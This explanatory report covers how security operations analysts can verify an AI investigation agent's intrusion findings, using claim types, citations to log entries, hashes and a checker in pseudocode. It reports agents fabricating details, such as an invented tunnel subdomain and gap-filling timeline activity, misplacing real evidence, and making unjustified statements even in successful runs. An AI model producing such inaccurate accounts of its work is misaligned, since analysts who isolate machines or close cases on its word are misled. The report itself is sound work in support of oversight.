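# Checking an AI agent's intrusion findings against log entries and rerunnable queries

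## What an investigation agent reports and what a reviewer must establish

An investigation agent is a language model that investigates a suspected computer intrusion by querying security data step by step, then reports its conclusions. The report's readers work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Based on the report, they may disconnect a machine from the network, reset a password or close the case. They did not see the queries run, so before they act they need a way to trace the report's statements back to the data.

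### Alerts, logs and the SIEM

Most work in a SOC begins with an alert, which software raises when network activity matches a detection rule, such as one for a burst of failed logons. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) reports that analysts handle tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. Many of the rest are what the paper calls benign triggers, where the rule worked as intended but the activity is legitimate in that organization, which only the local context can show. The analyst who picks up an alert either dismisses it as harmless or escalates it to a person who investigates further. Needless escalations waste that person's time, while an attack that is dismissed may never be examined again.

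The evidence is in logs. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, define a log as a record of events on an organization's computing assets. Each log entry contains information about one event. In practice, an entry is a row with a time, a source and fields such as an account name, a network address or a result code.

Rows from many machines are collected in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which analysts search with a query language. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government, notes that one source may store an address under "src_ip" and another under "sourceAddress", and that logs arrive from different time zones. A query written for one convention can miss entries that follow the other. Logs can also be missing from the SIEM altogether. If an organization forwards logs from only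 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the machines that handle logons on a Windows network, a search for an intruder on the other two will return nothing whether or not one was there.

### The agent's loop

An agent starts with a question about the alert, runs a query, and uses the result to choose its next question. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, includes one such run on a real alert. An address belonging to the organization had contacted an outside address over an encrypted connection, and the traffic matched the signature of a known backdoor. The agent first searched the logs for connections between the two addresses. It then looked up the outside domain on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many malware scanners. Another log search found the internal address behind the one in the alert. The agent identified the device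 from the DHCP log, which records which machine held which address at what time, and the device's owner from the organization's directory. It then reported that an intruder probably controlled the machine and that the SOC should isolate it.

Each of the last three lookups needs a value that the previous one returned, so one wrong address in the middle would have put an innocent person's name in the report. In *LEGION*, a benchmark for investigation agents, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that early missteps go unnoticed and determine where the agent looks in every later query.

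Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, divide the loop among three calls to a model. The first call picks up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and must add a keyword search. Ordinary program code then runs the queries and the search. The second call summarizes the results, and the third returns either a verdict (malicious, benign or uncertain) or a request for another round. The loop runs at most twice.

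When Eilertsen and colleagues gave four models only the alert and an overview of event counts, none classified a real attack as malicious in 100 runs each. With the search loop, the models did so in 81 to 100 of 100 runs, though on a single attack scenario. However, the model call that gives the verdict receives only the summary, so if the summary misstates a log entry, that call has no raw result to compare it with.

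### The report and the record behind it

An investigation agent gives the analyst a short report. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes one containing a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level, an explanation and a timeline of the investigation. A run takes 60 seconds on average.

The harness, the program around the model that limits its tools and enforces checks, can record every tool call and its result in an append-only audit log much longer than the report. Tsegai and colleagues keep a transcript of this kind for each alert in their tests. It shows whether the server rejected a query with an error or the query ran correctly and matched no records (an empty result), a difference that a report can easily blur. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance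 from the US standards agency, gives high priority to recording what investigators do and to preserving the integrity and provenance of those records. This advice suits investigation agents well, though it predates most of those in use today.

The model writes the report, so any word in it may be the model's own, whereas the harness only copies tool output. In the backdoor case, VirusTotal returned 17 detections from 95 scanners for the domain and none from 95 for the address. The report calls the domain "a confirmed SteamCleanup C2 host", where C2 means command and control, the channel an intruder uses to control a machine. The word "confirmed" came from the model, though the verdict may well be right. The report gives the 17 detections in the same sentence and includes the lookup results as evidence, so a reader can judge whether they justify the word without going to the audit log.

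Amouyal and colleagues score the investigation and the report separately. When they ran a team of agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents surfaced 64 percent of the attack events, but their reports contained only 37 percent of the expected findings. Events and findings are different units, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that the agents left evidence out of their reports. Reports can also include indicators of compromise (suspicious addresses, domains and the like) that do not belong to the attack. Across five agent designs running on GPT-5.5, only 61 to 72 percent of the reported indicators did.

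### An invented report with eight claims

A small invented case will serve as the worked example. A service account, the kind of account that a program uses to run its own tasks, logs in to file server FS-02 at 02:14 UTC. An alert follows, and an agent investigates. Its report tells a connected story in which an intruder gets in, packs up files and sends them out. A conclusion of this sort is a finding, and a finding consists of claims, the smallest statements in it that can be true or false by themselves. The report makes eight:

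1. The logon at 02:14:07 came from the address 10.4.7.114.
2. That address was workstation WS-114.
3. In the ten minutes before, there were 43 failed logons.
4. Someone created an archive at 02:31.
5. After that, 1.8 GB of data left for an outside address.
6. Whoever logged in made the archive.
7. The intruder touched no other server.
8. The intruder first got in by a phishing email.

Together, the eight findings cover most of what NIST expects from an incident analysis: the sequence of events, the assets involved in each, and the root cause. Some of the findings are faulty. A reviewer cannot tell which from the wording, because all eight are written in the same flat tone and those that look more exact are not necessarily more reliable.

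### What checking may cost

An agent saves no time if a reviewer has to repeat the whole investigation from the alert to check its findings. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), who deployed an agent in a university SOC, write in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that verification defeats the purpose of automation if it takes more effort than solving the ticket by hand. They call output verifiable when an analyst can confirm it without redoing the work.

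An agent can save only a little time. In the earlier trial by Banstola and colleagues, two researchers processed eight real tickets both by hand and with the agent. A ticket took about 13 minutes on average by hand and about eight and a half with the agent, so another five minutes of checking per ticket would have eliminated the saving. The researchers had also built the agent themselves, which probably biased the results in its favor.

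Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formula for the cost of handing a task to an AI system. Let *M* be the cost of doing the task by hand, *A* the cost of running the AI, and *V* the cost of checking its output. Let *e* be the chance that the output is wrong and *d* the chance that the check detects the error, after which the worker redoes the task. Delegation then saves effort only if

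*A* + *V* + *e* × *d* × *M* < *M*.

Suppose the task takes 13 minutes by hand, running the agent costs almost nothing, one report in five is wrong, and the check catches nine errors in ten. Redoing the work when the check finds an error takes an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 13, or about 2.3, minutes per report, so checking must take less than 10.7 minutes for the agent to save time. Reports from a less reliable agent need more checking but leave less time for it. If half of all reports are wrong, the limit drops to about 7 minutes.

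The inequality limits the effort spent on review but does not guarantee its quality. A reviewer who approves everything unread satisfies it, because *V* and *d* are both zero, and passes on every error. Deeper checks detect more, but Huang and colleagues assume that each further step takes more effort than the last, because the obvious errors are found first and the later ones require independent recomputation or a call to an expert. Their formula also leaves out the time a reviewer loses by wrongly rejecting a sound report. Splitting the report into claims reduces the work somewhat, because a reviewer who finds one bad claim can redo only that claim and whatever depends on it.

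In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the same problem across the whole economy, because the cost of producing output with AI keeps falling while human time to check it stays scarce.

### Three questions for each claim

Within that allowance, a reviewer has to determine whether the cited record exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the agent examined enough.

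The existence of the cited evidence is the easiest thing to establish. A citation links a claim to the log entry or tool output offered as evidence for it. For claim 1, it should lead to one logon entry for FS-02, timestamped 02:14:07, with 10.4.7.114 in the address field. A program can check whether the SIEM holds that entry. A detail that appears in no record the agent received or retrieved is a fabrication, however plausible it sounds.

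Deciding whether a record supports a claim takes judgment, because a real record can show less than the claim says. Banstola and colleagues describe an alert for a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The rule had matched the word "REVERSE", which is also the name of a database function. The rule match and the sending address's bad reputation were both real, and the agent treated them as strong evidence, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. An analyst then told the agent to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

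Numbers can mislead in the same way. One sample verdict from Eilertsen and colleagues cites 286 failed logons for one user from 127.0.0.1 as a sign of a focused password-guessing attack. The count is easy to verify, but every computer uses 127.0.0.1 as the address for itself, so it doesn't show where an attacker was. Reviewers also need to convert times to the same time zone before comparing them. In the backdoor case, the alert is timed at 19:22:11 UTC and the DHCP entry at 14:23:35 EST, which look five hours apart but differ by 84 seconds. Similarly, a DHCP entry that names WS-114 supports claim 2 only if the workstation held the address at 02:14:07 UTC.

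A reviewer has to look at the whole investigation to judge whether the agent examined enough, because no single citation can show that. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, as in ordinary SOC work, the agent begins with one alert and decides what to retrieve and when to stop. It can stop too early, or it can search before all the related events have reached the SIEM. Because those events may arrive late, Google has its agent wait five minutes after an alert by default.

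Claim 7 depends on this question more than on the other two. An agent could run ten searches correctly, cite each one accurately, and still be wrong because the intruder moved to a server that none of them covered. NIST warns that a superficial search for other affected machines can lead an organization to underestimate an incident, which then continues undetected. To accept claim 7, a reviewer needs to know which servers the organization runs, which of them send their logs to the SIEM, and which of those the agent's queries covered.

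## Sorting a report's claims by how they fail and what checking them costs

A reviewer can settle claim 1 with a single lookup in the SIEM, but claim 7 may take hours because it is a different type of claim. Claims of the same type tend to go wrong in the same way and take about the same effort to check, so sorting them by type first shows a reviewer which ones will take the most time.

### Splitting the report

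Agents often pack several claims into one sentence. Suppose the agent in the invented case had written: "After 43 failed attempts, the intruder logged in from WS-114 (10.4.7.114) at 02:14:07 and archived files to steal them." The count, address, machine and archive each need their own evidence. The wording also implies that the same person logged in and archived the files, and that the motive was theft. Calling that person "the intruder" assumes the logon was hostile, although a nightly backup job also logs in with a service account, archives files and sends them off site.

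A practical rule is to split claims until each one could be false while the others stayed true. If WS-114 released 10.4.7.114 an hour before the logon, claim 2 is false but claim 1 is still true, so they have to be separate.

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, automate both the splitting and a first check. Their program extracts the claims from a draft incident report and looks for each one in a set of facts about the attack. It then computes a faithfulness score:

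*F* = supported claims ÷ all claims.

A draft that scores below 0.8 goes back to the model for rewriting. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with 0.83, so about one claim in six had no support. Each unsupported claim in a report lowers the score by the same amount, whether it gives the number of failed logons or states that the intruder touched no other server. The facts that claims are checked against come from other models, which select the events that seem to matter, so a claim can match those facts and still misdescribe the logs.

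### Eight types of claim

Each claim in the invented report stands for one type.

| Claim | Type | Check | Rough cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Someone created an archive at 02:31 | A record exists | Look up the log entry | Seconds | No such entry, or one for a different event |
| 1. The logon came from 10.4.7.114 | A field has a value | Compare the field with the claim | Seconds | Value invented or copied from another entry |
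| 3. There were 43 failed logons | A count | Read the query's filter and time range, then run it again | 2 minutes | Wrong time range, duplicates, cut-off results |
| 2. The address was WS-114 | An identity | Find the DHCP entry that covers 02:14:07 | 3 minutes | Real entry, wrong time |
| 5. After that, 1.8 GB left | An order of events | Put both times on one clock | 5 minutes | Clocks disagree, or a time marks the end of an event |
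| 6. Whoever logged in made the archive | A cause | Find a record that ties the two events together | 10 to 30 minutes | The events only happened close together |
| 7. The intruder touched no other server | An absence | Compare servers, log coverage and queries | 30 minutes to several hours | The search missed a source |
| 8. The intruder got in by phishing | An origin or motive | Find the email and trace it to the stolen account | Hours, or impossible | A familiar story fills a gap |

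The times are rough estimates for an analyst who knows the SIEM. The first five checks take about ten minutes in total, and any one of the last three can take longer than that.

A program can check the first two rows without a person, because it only has to find an entry and compare a field. The comparison is worth running even on values that look ordinary. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested how well models extract network addresses from disguised code. Gemini reported addresses that were not in the code at a rate of 4.8 percent, while the models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed under 0.25 percent. The invented addresses clustered in the private ranges that organizations use on their internal networks. The address in claim 1 is in one of these ranges, so it would look right to an analyst even if it were not in the log.

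Counts are harder to check because the number depends on the agent's query, so the reviewer has to read the query as well as its result. "43 failed logons" could mean failures on FS-02, failures by this account anywhere, or failures by every account. A Windows network may also record the same failed attempt twice, once on the file server and once on the machine that checks passwords, and a query over both sources will then count it twice.

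### Claims that join two records

Identity, order and cause are relations between records, and a single log entry usually doesn't contain them. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the relations that investigators rely on, including ownership, sequence in time and causation. These are easy to confuse. The paper's example of causation treats a match between a network address and a time as a way to establish a suspect's direct involvement. The match shows only that the address was active then, and someone else may have been using the machine.

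Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, measured how often a model gets such links wrong. They had GPT-4 pull names, email addresses, times and similar items from the databases on a phone, then checked the results against the known solutions to a forensic competition. Of 42 items, 40 were correct. The system then built 72 links between items, and 68 were correct. The four errors were in two of the five links between an email address and an application, and two of the 24 between a time and an application. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that an average error rate can hide one unreliable kind of link.

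The study attributes these errors to three causes. Some records lacked the fields that would show which application they belonged to, and the system assigned a time from one of them to Twitter. Others were damaged. GPT-4 correctly repaired a corrupted email address, but too little information remained to link it to an application. In other cases, the model assumed that two items were connected because they appeared together, so it linked a stranger's email address to Twitter with no log to support it. Every item carried an identifier that led back to its row in the phone's database, so checking only that the row existed would not have caught these errors. The study also reports a recall of 100 percent, meaning that the model found everything relevant, but this figure was assumed rather than measured.

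Claim 5 depends on two clocks, because FS-02 recorded the archive and a firewall probably recorded the transfer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection research treats time, lists one timeline tool that assumes the investigated machine's clock is correct. For *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from a public set of recorded attacks. The official attack times often differed by seconds from the times in the logs, so three researchers had to match the events by hand.

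A difference of a few seconds doesn't matter if the transfer began ten minutes after the archive was created. The reviewer needs the connection's start time, though, because some firewalls write their entry when a connection closes. A long transfer that began at 02:20 could appear in the log at 02:40, after the creation of an archive that it cannot have contained.

An agent may also invent activity when records are missing. In a scenario from *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026), an agent reconstructing a user's activity from incomplete copies of a phone's memory filled the gaps this way and produced a timeline that looked complete. A human investigator marked the gaps and left them empty.

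For claim 6, the reviewer needs a record that links the logon to the archive. Windows gives each logon session an identifier, and if the organization records program starts, the entry for the archiving program includes the identifier of the session that started it. If that identifier matches the 02:14:07 logon, the claim has good support. Without those entries, the reviewer has only the account name and the 17-minute gap to go on. A service account may have several sessions open at once, so the account name alone doesn't show which session created the archive.

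Claims 7 and 8 go beyond the records the agent found. Anand and colleagues asked five models to spot lateral movement, an intruder's step from one machine to another, in the recorded attacks. The models found between one and seven of the 19 instances. In claim 7, an agent that mentions no other server may likewise have missed evidence available to it. FS-02 holds no evidence for claim 8. The phishing email, if there was one, would appear in mail logs, perhaps from months earlier, which the organization may have deleted. Until someone finds the email, the correct entry for the origin is "unknown".

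### Error rates in the Google study

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) is an early study that measured errors in model-written incident summaries. It involved 18 Google security analysts and 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized each incident from the investigators' notes. Fifteen of the analysts then compared these summaries with the ones their colleagues had written at the time, shown in random order, and said which they preferred and why. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons.

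The analysts faulted the model for omitting important details in 73 comparisons (35 percent of all comparisons) and for inaccuracies in 89 (42 percent). Several analysts could judge the same summary, so the share of the 50 summaries that contained an error could differ from 42 percent.

The omissions are less serious than they look, because analysts judged the model's summary more complete than the human one in 87 comparisons (41 percent), and the prompt had asked for two or three sentences without technical words or dates. Inaccuracies were much more one-sided, with analysts criticizing the facts in the human summary in only nine comparisons (4 percent). That figure may understate human error somewhat, since it counts only mistakes that analysts mentioned when explaining what was better about the model's version.

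Many of the inaccuracies the analysts described involved claims about identity, cause or origin. One summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Another implied that security software had blocked the malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. A third attributed the security analyst's advice to a support engineer. The summaries also included a guess about how a key had leaked and a claim, found nowhere in the notes, that a project's owner was improving security. The model had all the notes in its input, whereas an investigation agent has to search for its evidence and so has more opportunities to go wrong.

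The study also gives an idea of how long checking takes. Analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts into finished summaries and corrected at least one factual error in 44 of them. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing a summary from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. One analyst found that fixing a draft with invented facts took longer than writing a new summary, because of the fact-checking.

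### Newer error rates

Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, the SIABench benchmark. It has 25 incidents with 229 questions, mostly drawn from platforms that train junior analysts. The agent runs forensic tools on files such as network recordings and memory copies, and answers the questions one at a time. It can fail by giving a wrong answer, giving up, or running out of turns.

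| Model | Wrong answer | Gave up | Ran out of turns | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 25.8% | 0.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 7.4% | 0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 18.3% |

Wrong answers matter most to a reviewer because they look like any other answer, whereas an agent that gives up leaves a visible gap. GPT-5 failed less than half as often as GPT-4o, but most of the improvement came from giving up less. Wrong answers made up 42 percent of GPT-4o's failures and 77 percent of GPT-5's. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better on wrong answers, giving about half as many as its predecessor. The benchmark does not cover the successors to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

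Jajodia and colleagues list outright invention among the top three causes of failure for only three of their 11 models. For GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main causes were badly formed commands and earlier failures that made later questions unanswerable. Several older models also investigated too shallowly. When asked which address had been scanning the network, weaker models named the one that had sent the most packets, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of a scan. The packet count in a weaker model's answer can be accurate, so a reviewer who checks only that number will miss the error.

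Anand and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller models. When a model correctly spotted an attack, its explanation usually captured the main steps and added few false details. The models had more trouble with harmless activity. In ten recordings without an attack, divided into 145 blocks of log lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 116 blocks malicious and GPT-5 called 12. Unusual names and high volumes of activity seemed to trigger these false alarms. A service account that moves 1.8 GB at night also produces a high volume of activity, so the unstated claim that there was an intruder needs its own check.

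*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a system that attaches citations to its accounts of alerts and has a reported hallucination rate of 0.1 percent on 1,000 alerts, much lower than Google's 42 percent. The two figures are hard to compare because Google's includes real facts that the model attributed to the wrong person or put in the wrong order, and a system that invents almost nothing can still misread what it cites.

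In experiments by Phan and colleagues, the mix of errors shifted when a system checked claims against evidence. The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, so the error rates are out of date. The full method reduced invented events from 21.4 to 6.1 percent and timing errors from 25.8 to 11.2 percent, which left timing errors nearly twice as common as invented events. Reports from a fixed template with blanks for the facts had even fewer invented events (5.2 percent) but missed critical evidence at a rate of 22.5 percent.

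A correct conclusion doesn't guarantee correct details either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found false, misleading or unjustified statements in 94.7 percent of agents' failed runs on hacking exercises and in 47.8 percent of successful ones. That category is broad, and hacking exercises differ from intrusion investigations, but the rate in successful runs is a reason to check a report's claims even when its verdict is plainly right.

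### Grounding failures in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied errors in a working SOC, where there is no answer key as there is in a benchmark, during 14 months of fieldwork at a university. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as analysts and built an agent around the steps they had learned. All the agent's tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes time but changes nothing on the network. The agent runs on a machine inside the SOC, which keeps internal names and addresses in the organization. It mostly uses GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model.

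When the agent looks something up, ordinary program code in its tools also opens the service's web page and saves a screenshot for the report. The model handles only text, so it cannot produce the image itself. An analyst can confirm a reputation score in seconds by looking at the screenshot.

During the last four months, experienced analysts could use the agent on real tickets. The researchers compared the agent's transcript with the analyst's final report for 108 tickets. Six analysts worked on these tickets, but three of them handled 100. Two researchers labeled each transcript and report pair, using codes that included fabricated statements and invalid tool calls. In 98 tickets, the final report reused at least part of the agent's text, so an error in the agent's draft could easily end up in the final report.

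On three tickets, the agent produced something with no basis in the material it was given. Two of these were invalid tool calls. In one, the agent passed a network address to a tool that accepts only domain names, and in the other it called a tool that didn't exist. The tool layer checks its input, so both calls failed with an error and nobody had to spot the mistake.

The third was a fabrication. An alert had fired on a domain-name pattern typical of tunnels, which are services that make a private machine reachable from the internet. The agent's draft listed a specific subdomain that fitted the pattern as a suspicious indicator, but that subdomain appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. The analyst discovered this only by asking the agent where the subdomain had come from.

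The invented subdomain nearly got through because it fit what the analyst expected to see in a report on a tunnel alert. A language model writes what is likely to come next in a given kind of text, and a report on a tunnel alert is likely to name a tunnel subdomain. Analysts usually catch errors by noticing something odd, such as a date in the future or an address from the wrong network, but a detail modeled on the alert itself doesn't look odd. The two bad tool calls also went through a program that could reject them, while the draft did not. To find this kind of error, a reviewer has to ask for the source of details that look normal.

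### Real details in the wrong place

The fourth error in the deployment was of a different kind. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their own network address, which triggered an alert because some password-stealing malware uses such sites. As background, the alert linked to a VirusTotal page for one sample of that malware, identified by its hash, a string computed from the file's contents. Nothing connected the sample to the computer, and the agent had written in its own draft that it found no matching program activity there. It still reported the malware as present and looked up the hash on VirusTotal. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

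This hash appeared in the material the agent received, so it was not a fabrication. A program that searches the agent's input for every detail in its report would have flagged the invented subdomain and passed the hash. The VirusTotal lookup would also have returned a genuine result about real malware. The claim that the file was on that computer was false, and only a record from the computer could have supported it.

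Other systems show the same weakness. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) studied models that write detection rules from descriptions of software flaws. Hallucinations rose quickly when the researchers added sample attack code. One explanation they give is that the model may copy example addresses from the code into the rule. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) traced four fabrications by a working agent to material the surrounding system had put in its input, such as old alerts and error messages. The paper recommends labeling each piece of text with its origin before the model reads it. For a SOC, that would mean marking the background section of an alert as reference material. A reviewer can likewise check whether a detail came from the organization's own logs or from a description of typical attacks.

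Even if Banstola and colleagues found every fabrication, one in 108 tickets is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent. The researchers set out to study how people used the drafts, and left an independent test of the drafts' accuracy to later work.

### Which claims to check first

Errors in an investigation tend to come in groups. In the tests by Jajodia and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 82 percent of an incident's questions correctly on average, and it got every question right in eight of the 25 incidents. If errors were scattered at random, with about nine questions per incident, it would have had only about four perfect results. Errors cluster partly because some incidents are harder than others and partly because some questions depend on others. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious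 PDF from a network recording cannot answer any questions about its contents.

The invented report has the same structure. If the address in claim 1 is wrong, then claim 2 names the wrong workstation, and any search for that address on other servers provides little evidence about claim 7. Claim 1 should be checked first because checking it takes seconds. If it fails, the reviewer can send the report back without checking the rest, which would take an hour.

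After that, the order depends on what the SOC has to decide. Disconnecting WS-114 depends mainly on claims 1 and 2, which take a few minutes to check. Telling customers that their data may have left the organization depends on claim 5 and on what was in the archive. Closing the case depends on claim 7, which takes the most work of the claims that the SOC can still hope to settle from its own logs. Claim 8 can remain unknown in the meantime, although the SOC will eventually need an answer to keep the intruder from returning the same way.

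## Requiring citations to specific log entries

A reviewer can check claim 1 in seconds only if the report identifies the log entry behind it. If the agent writes "according to the FS-02 logs", the reviewer has to search for the entry the agent read and may find a different one. A SOC can prevent this by setting the harness to refuse any claim without a precise citation, which also lets a program do part of the review.

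### What a citation contains

A usable citation has five parts. For claim 1 they might look like this:

| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Windows security log of FS-02 | Shows which system recorded the event |
| Record identifier | fs02_security_881204 | Leads to exactly one entry |
| Event time | 02:14:07 UTC | Places the event among others |
| Quoted fields | result = success, source address = 10.4.7.114 | Shows what the agent takes the entry to contain |
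| Hash of the entry | 7d30f2ab… | Reveals later changes to the entry |

The model should supply the identifier and the quoted fields so that the checker can compare what the model reported with the log. The harness should copy the source, time and hash from the stored entry, because a language model can't reliably compute a hash.

The hash is computed with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 64 characters. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different string. The harness hashes the entry when the agent retrieves it, and the reviewer's tool hashes it again later. If the two strings differ, the entry has changed in between, perhaps because someone tampered with it or because the SIEM now parses that log differently. If they match, the reviewer is seeing the same entry the agent saw, although that entry may have been wrong from the start.

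Quoted fields are only useful if the stored values are exact, so *witness*, an open-source program that checks the findings of forensic agents, keeps the cells of a spreadsheet export as text. Converting account 00417 to a number would give 417, which could be someone else's account. The program also stores an empty list as a value, so a reviewer can tell whether a service returned no tags or was never queried.

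A finding needs a few fields besides its citations. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a format for findings about misbehaving AI agents, with separate fields for the state of the evidence and the possible impact. A single combined score could give a poorly supported claim of data theft the same rank as a well-supported claim about something trivial. The format also has fields for assumptions and limitations. For claim 2, the agent would have to record there its assumption that WS-114 held the address at 02:14.

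### Citing an entry or citing a tool call

Some agents cite the tool call that returned the evidence instead of the evidence itself. Suppose the agent asked the SIEM for every logon to FS-02 that week and received 4,000 rows. A citation to that call shows that the query ran, but the reviewer still has to search those rows for the evidence, if there is any. A program can't check the agent's reading, because it has no particular row to compare it with. The documentation for *witness* describes an agent that cites a genuine list of a computer's processes but misreports row 12. Checking the call's identifier doesn't catch the error, because the call did take place.

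Agents can cite single entries even in very large log collections. *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer, 2025) presents a Google agent that picks out the individual log records belonging to an attack. The agent works in Timesketch, an open-source tool that builds incident timelines from up to hundreds of millions of records. The paper reports high precision and recall in identifying individual records in tests on 100 real compromised systems.

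For some claims, though, the tool call is the right citation. Claim 3 depends on there being exactly 43 entries, and claim 7 depends on searches that found nothing. No single entry can support either claim, so the reviewer needs the query and its complete result. A claim about one event can cite both the entry, as evidence, and the tool call, as a record of how the agent found the entry.

Each claim has to be explicitly linked to a log entry, even where a reader could work out the link. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) examined whether people or programs analyzing an agent's saved records can check which source the agent relied on. A reader may guess the source correctly, but the guess is not evidence because nothing in the file confirms it. In each of the paper's studies, two readers produced 512 readings of the same 64 cases. When the file included the links, both readers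 made more decisions that the records could support.

### Stable record identifiers

A record identifier should lead to the same entry next month, and when another analyst uses it. "Row 12 of the results" can point to a different entry once someone sorts the results differently or a late entry arrives.

One solution is to compute the identifier from the record's location. In the phone study, Khatiwala and colleagues used this formula:

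identifier = first 8 characters of SHA-256(device ID + file path + database name) + "_" + table name + "_" + row number

Row 42 of the messages table in one WhatsApp database was given the identifier 788492af_messages_42. Anyone with the same copy of the phone's data can recompute it, and rows from two databases with the same name in different folders get different identifiers. A log entry's identifier would similarly be computed from the machine, the log's name and the entry's number.

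A hash shortened to eight characters can reliably identify databases on a phone, but it is too short for individual log entries in a SIEM. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion values, so the chance that any two of the 2,864 databases in the study shared a hash was about 0.1 percent. If a SIEM shortened its entry hashes to the same length, the chance of at least one duplicate among 100,000 entries would be about 69 percent. Keeping all 64 characters avoids this problem with little overhead.

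The formula also leaves out the record's contents. If someone edits row 42, its identifier stays the same, so the citation needs a separate hash of the entry. *witness* instead computes a tool call's identifier from the tool, its settings and a hash of everything the tool returned, then derives each record's identifier from the call. Any change to the output therefore breaks every citation to it. That suits a fixed copy of a computer's memory. In a SIEM, identifiers based on location work better, because late entries keep arriving and one new row would invalidate all the citations to a query.

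### A checker in three steps

With citations in this form, a short program can check a claim:

```
check(claim):
    if claim has no citations:
        return "unsupported: no citation"

    for each citation in claim:
        # Step 1: the reference resolves
        entry = find(citation.source, citation.record_id)
        if entry is missing or sha256(entry) != citation.hash:
            return "rejected: no such entry, or it has changed"

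        # Step 2: the stated values match
        for each (field, value) in citation.quoted_fields:
            if entry[field] != value:
                return "rejected: wrong value in " + field

    # Step 3: the record supports the claim
    if a rule exists for claim.type:
        return rule(claim)     # supported, refuted or undecided
    return "undecided: a person must judge"
```

A program can carry out steps 1 and 2 for every claim that cites log entries, but it can carry out step 3 only where someone has written a rule for that type of claim.

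The comparison in step 2 has to be strict. *witness* reports seven defects found by attacking its own program with 120 test cases. In one, a process number written in full-width digits, a typographic variant of ordinary digits, matched the real number. In another, a claimed value of 1 matched a field that contained "true". The program now rejects both. It still accepts differences in capitalization in a Windows program name, and records that it did so. A strict comparison can also reject a careful agent's claim. Windows cuts some program names off after 14 characters, so an agent that completes "subject_srv.ex" to "subject_srv.exe" gets a rejection and has to quote the shorter form.

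An agent can pass step 2 and still write a sentence that goes beyond the quoted fields. For example, "An administrator logged in from 10.4.7.114" would pass even if the citation quoted only the address. The harness should compare every name, number and time in the sentence with the quoted fields, or build the sentence from those fields. It can also check the values again when it produces the final report. *witness* rereads each value from storage as it writes the report and does not issue the report if any value has changed.

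A looser version of step 2 requires only a quotation. *Holmes* (2026) is an agent that investigates floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. Its instructions require at least one exact quotation from the evidence in each key item. Searching the evidence for the quotation catches invented text. But the rule sets no minimum length and doesn't tie the quotation to a particular record, so an agent could quote a genuine address and attach it to the wrong event.

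### Rules for the third step

A rule for step 3 describes what would make a claim of a given type true or false. *witness* lists the evidence that would refute each type of finding. A claim stands if the program looks for that evidence and finds none, and fails if it finds some. The claim stays out of the report until someone has run the tool that would settle it.

In one test, the claim was that a program on a clean computer had contacted an intruder's outside server at 172.16.4.10. The connection was real and every quoted value matched, so the claim passed steps 1 and 2. But 172.16.4.10, like 10.4.7.114, is a private address, so it could not belong to an outside server, and the rule refuted the claim.

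Rules can also require more than one kind of evidence. VERDICT's *Architecture*, which documents another forensic agent, describes a rule that downgrades any claim that a program ran unless two different kinds of record support it. Amcache, a list of program files that Windows keeps, is not enough by itself, because a file can be on a computer without ever having run.

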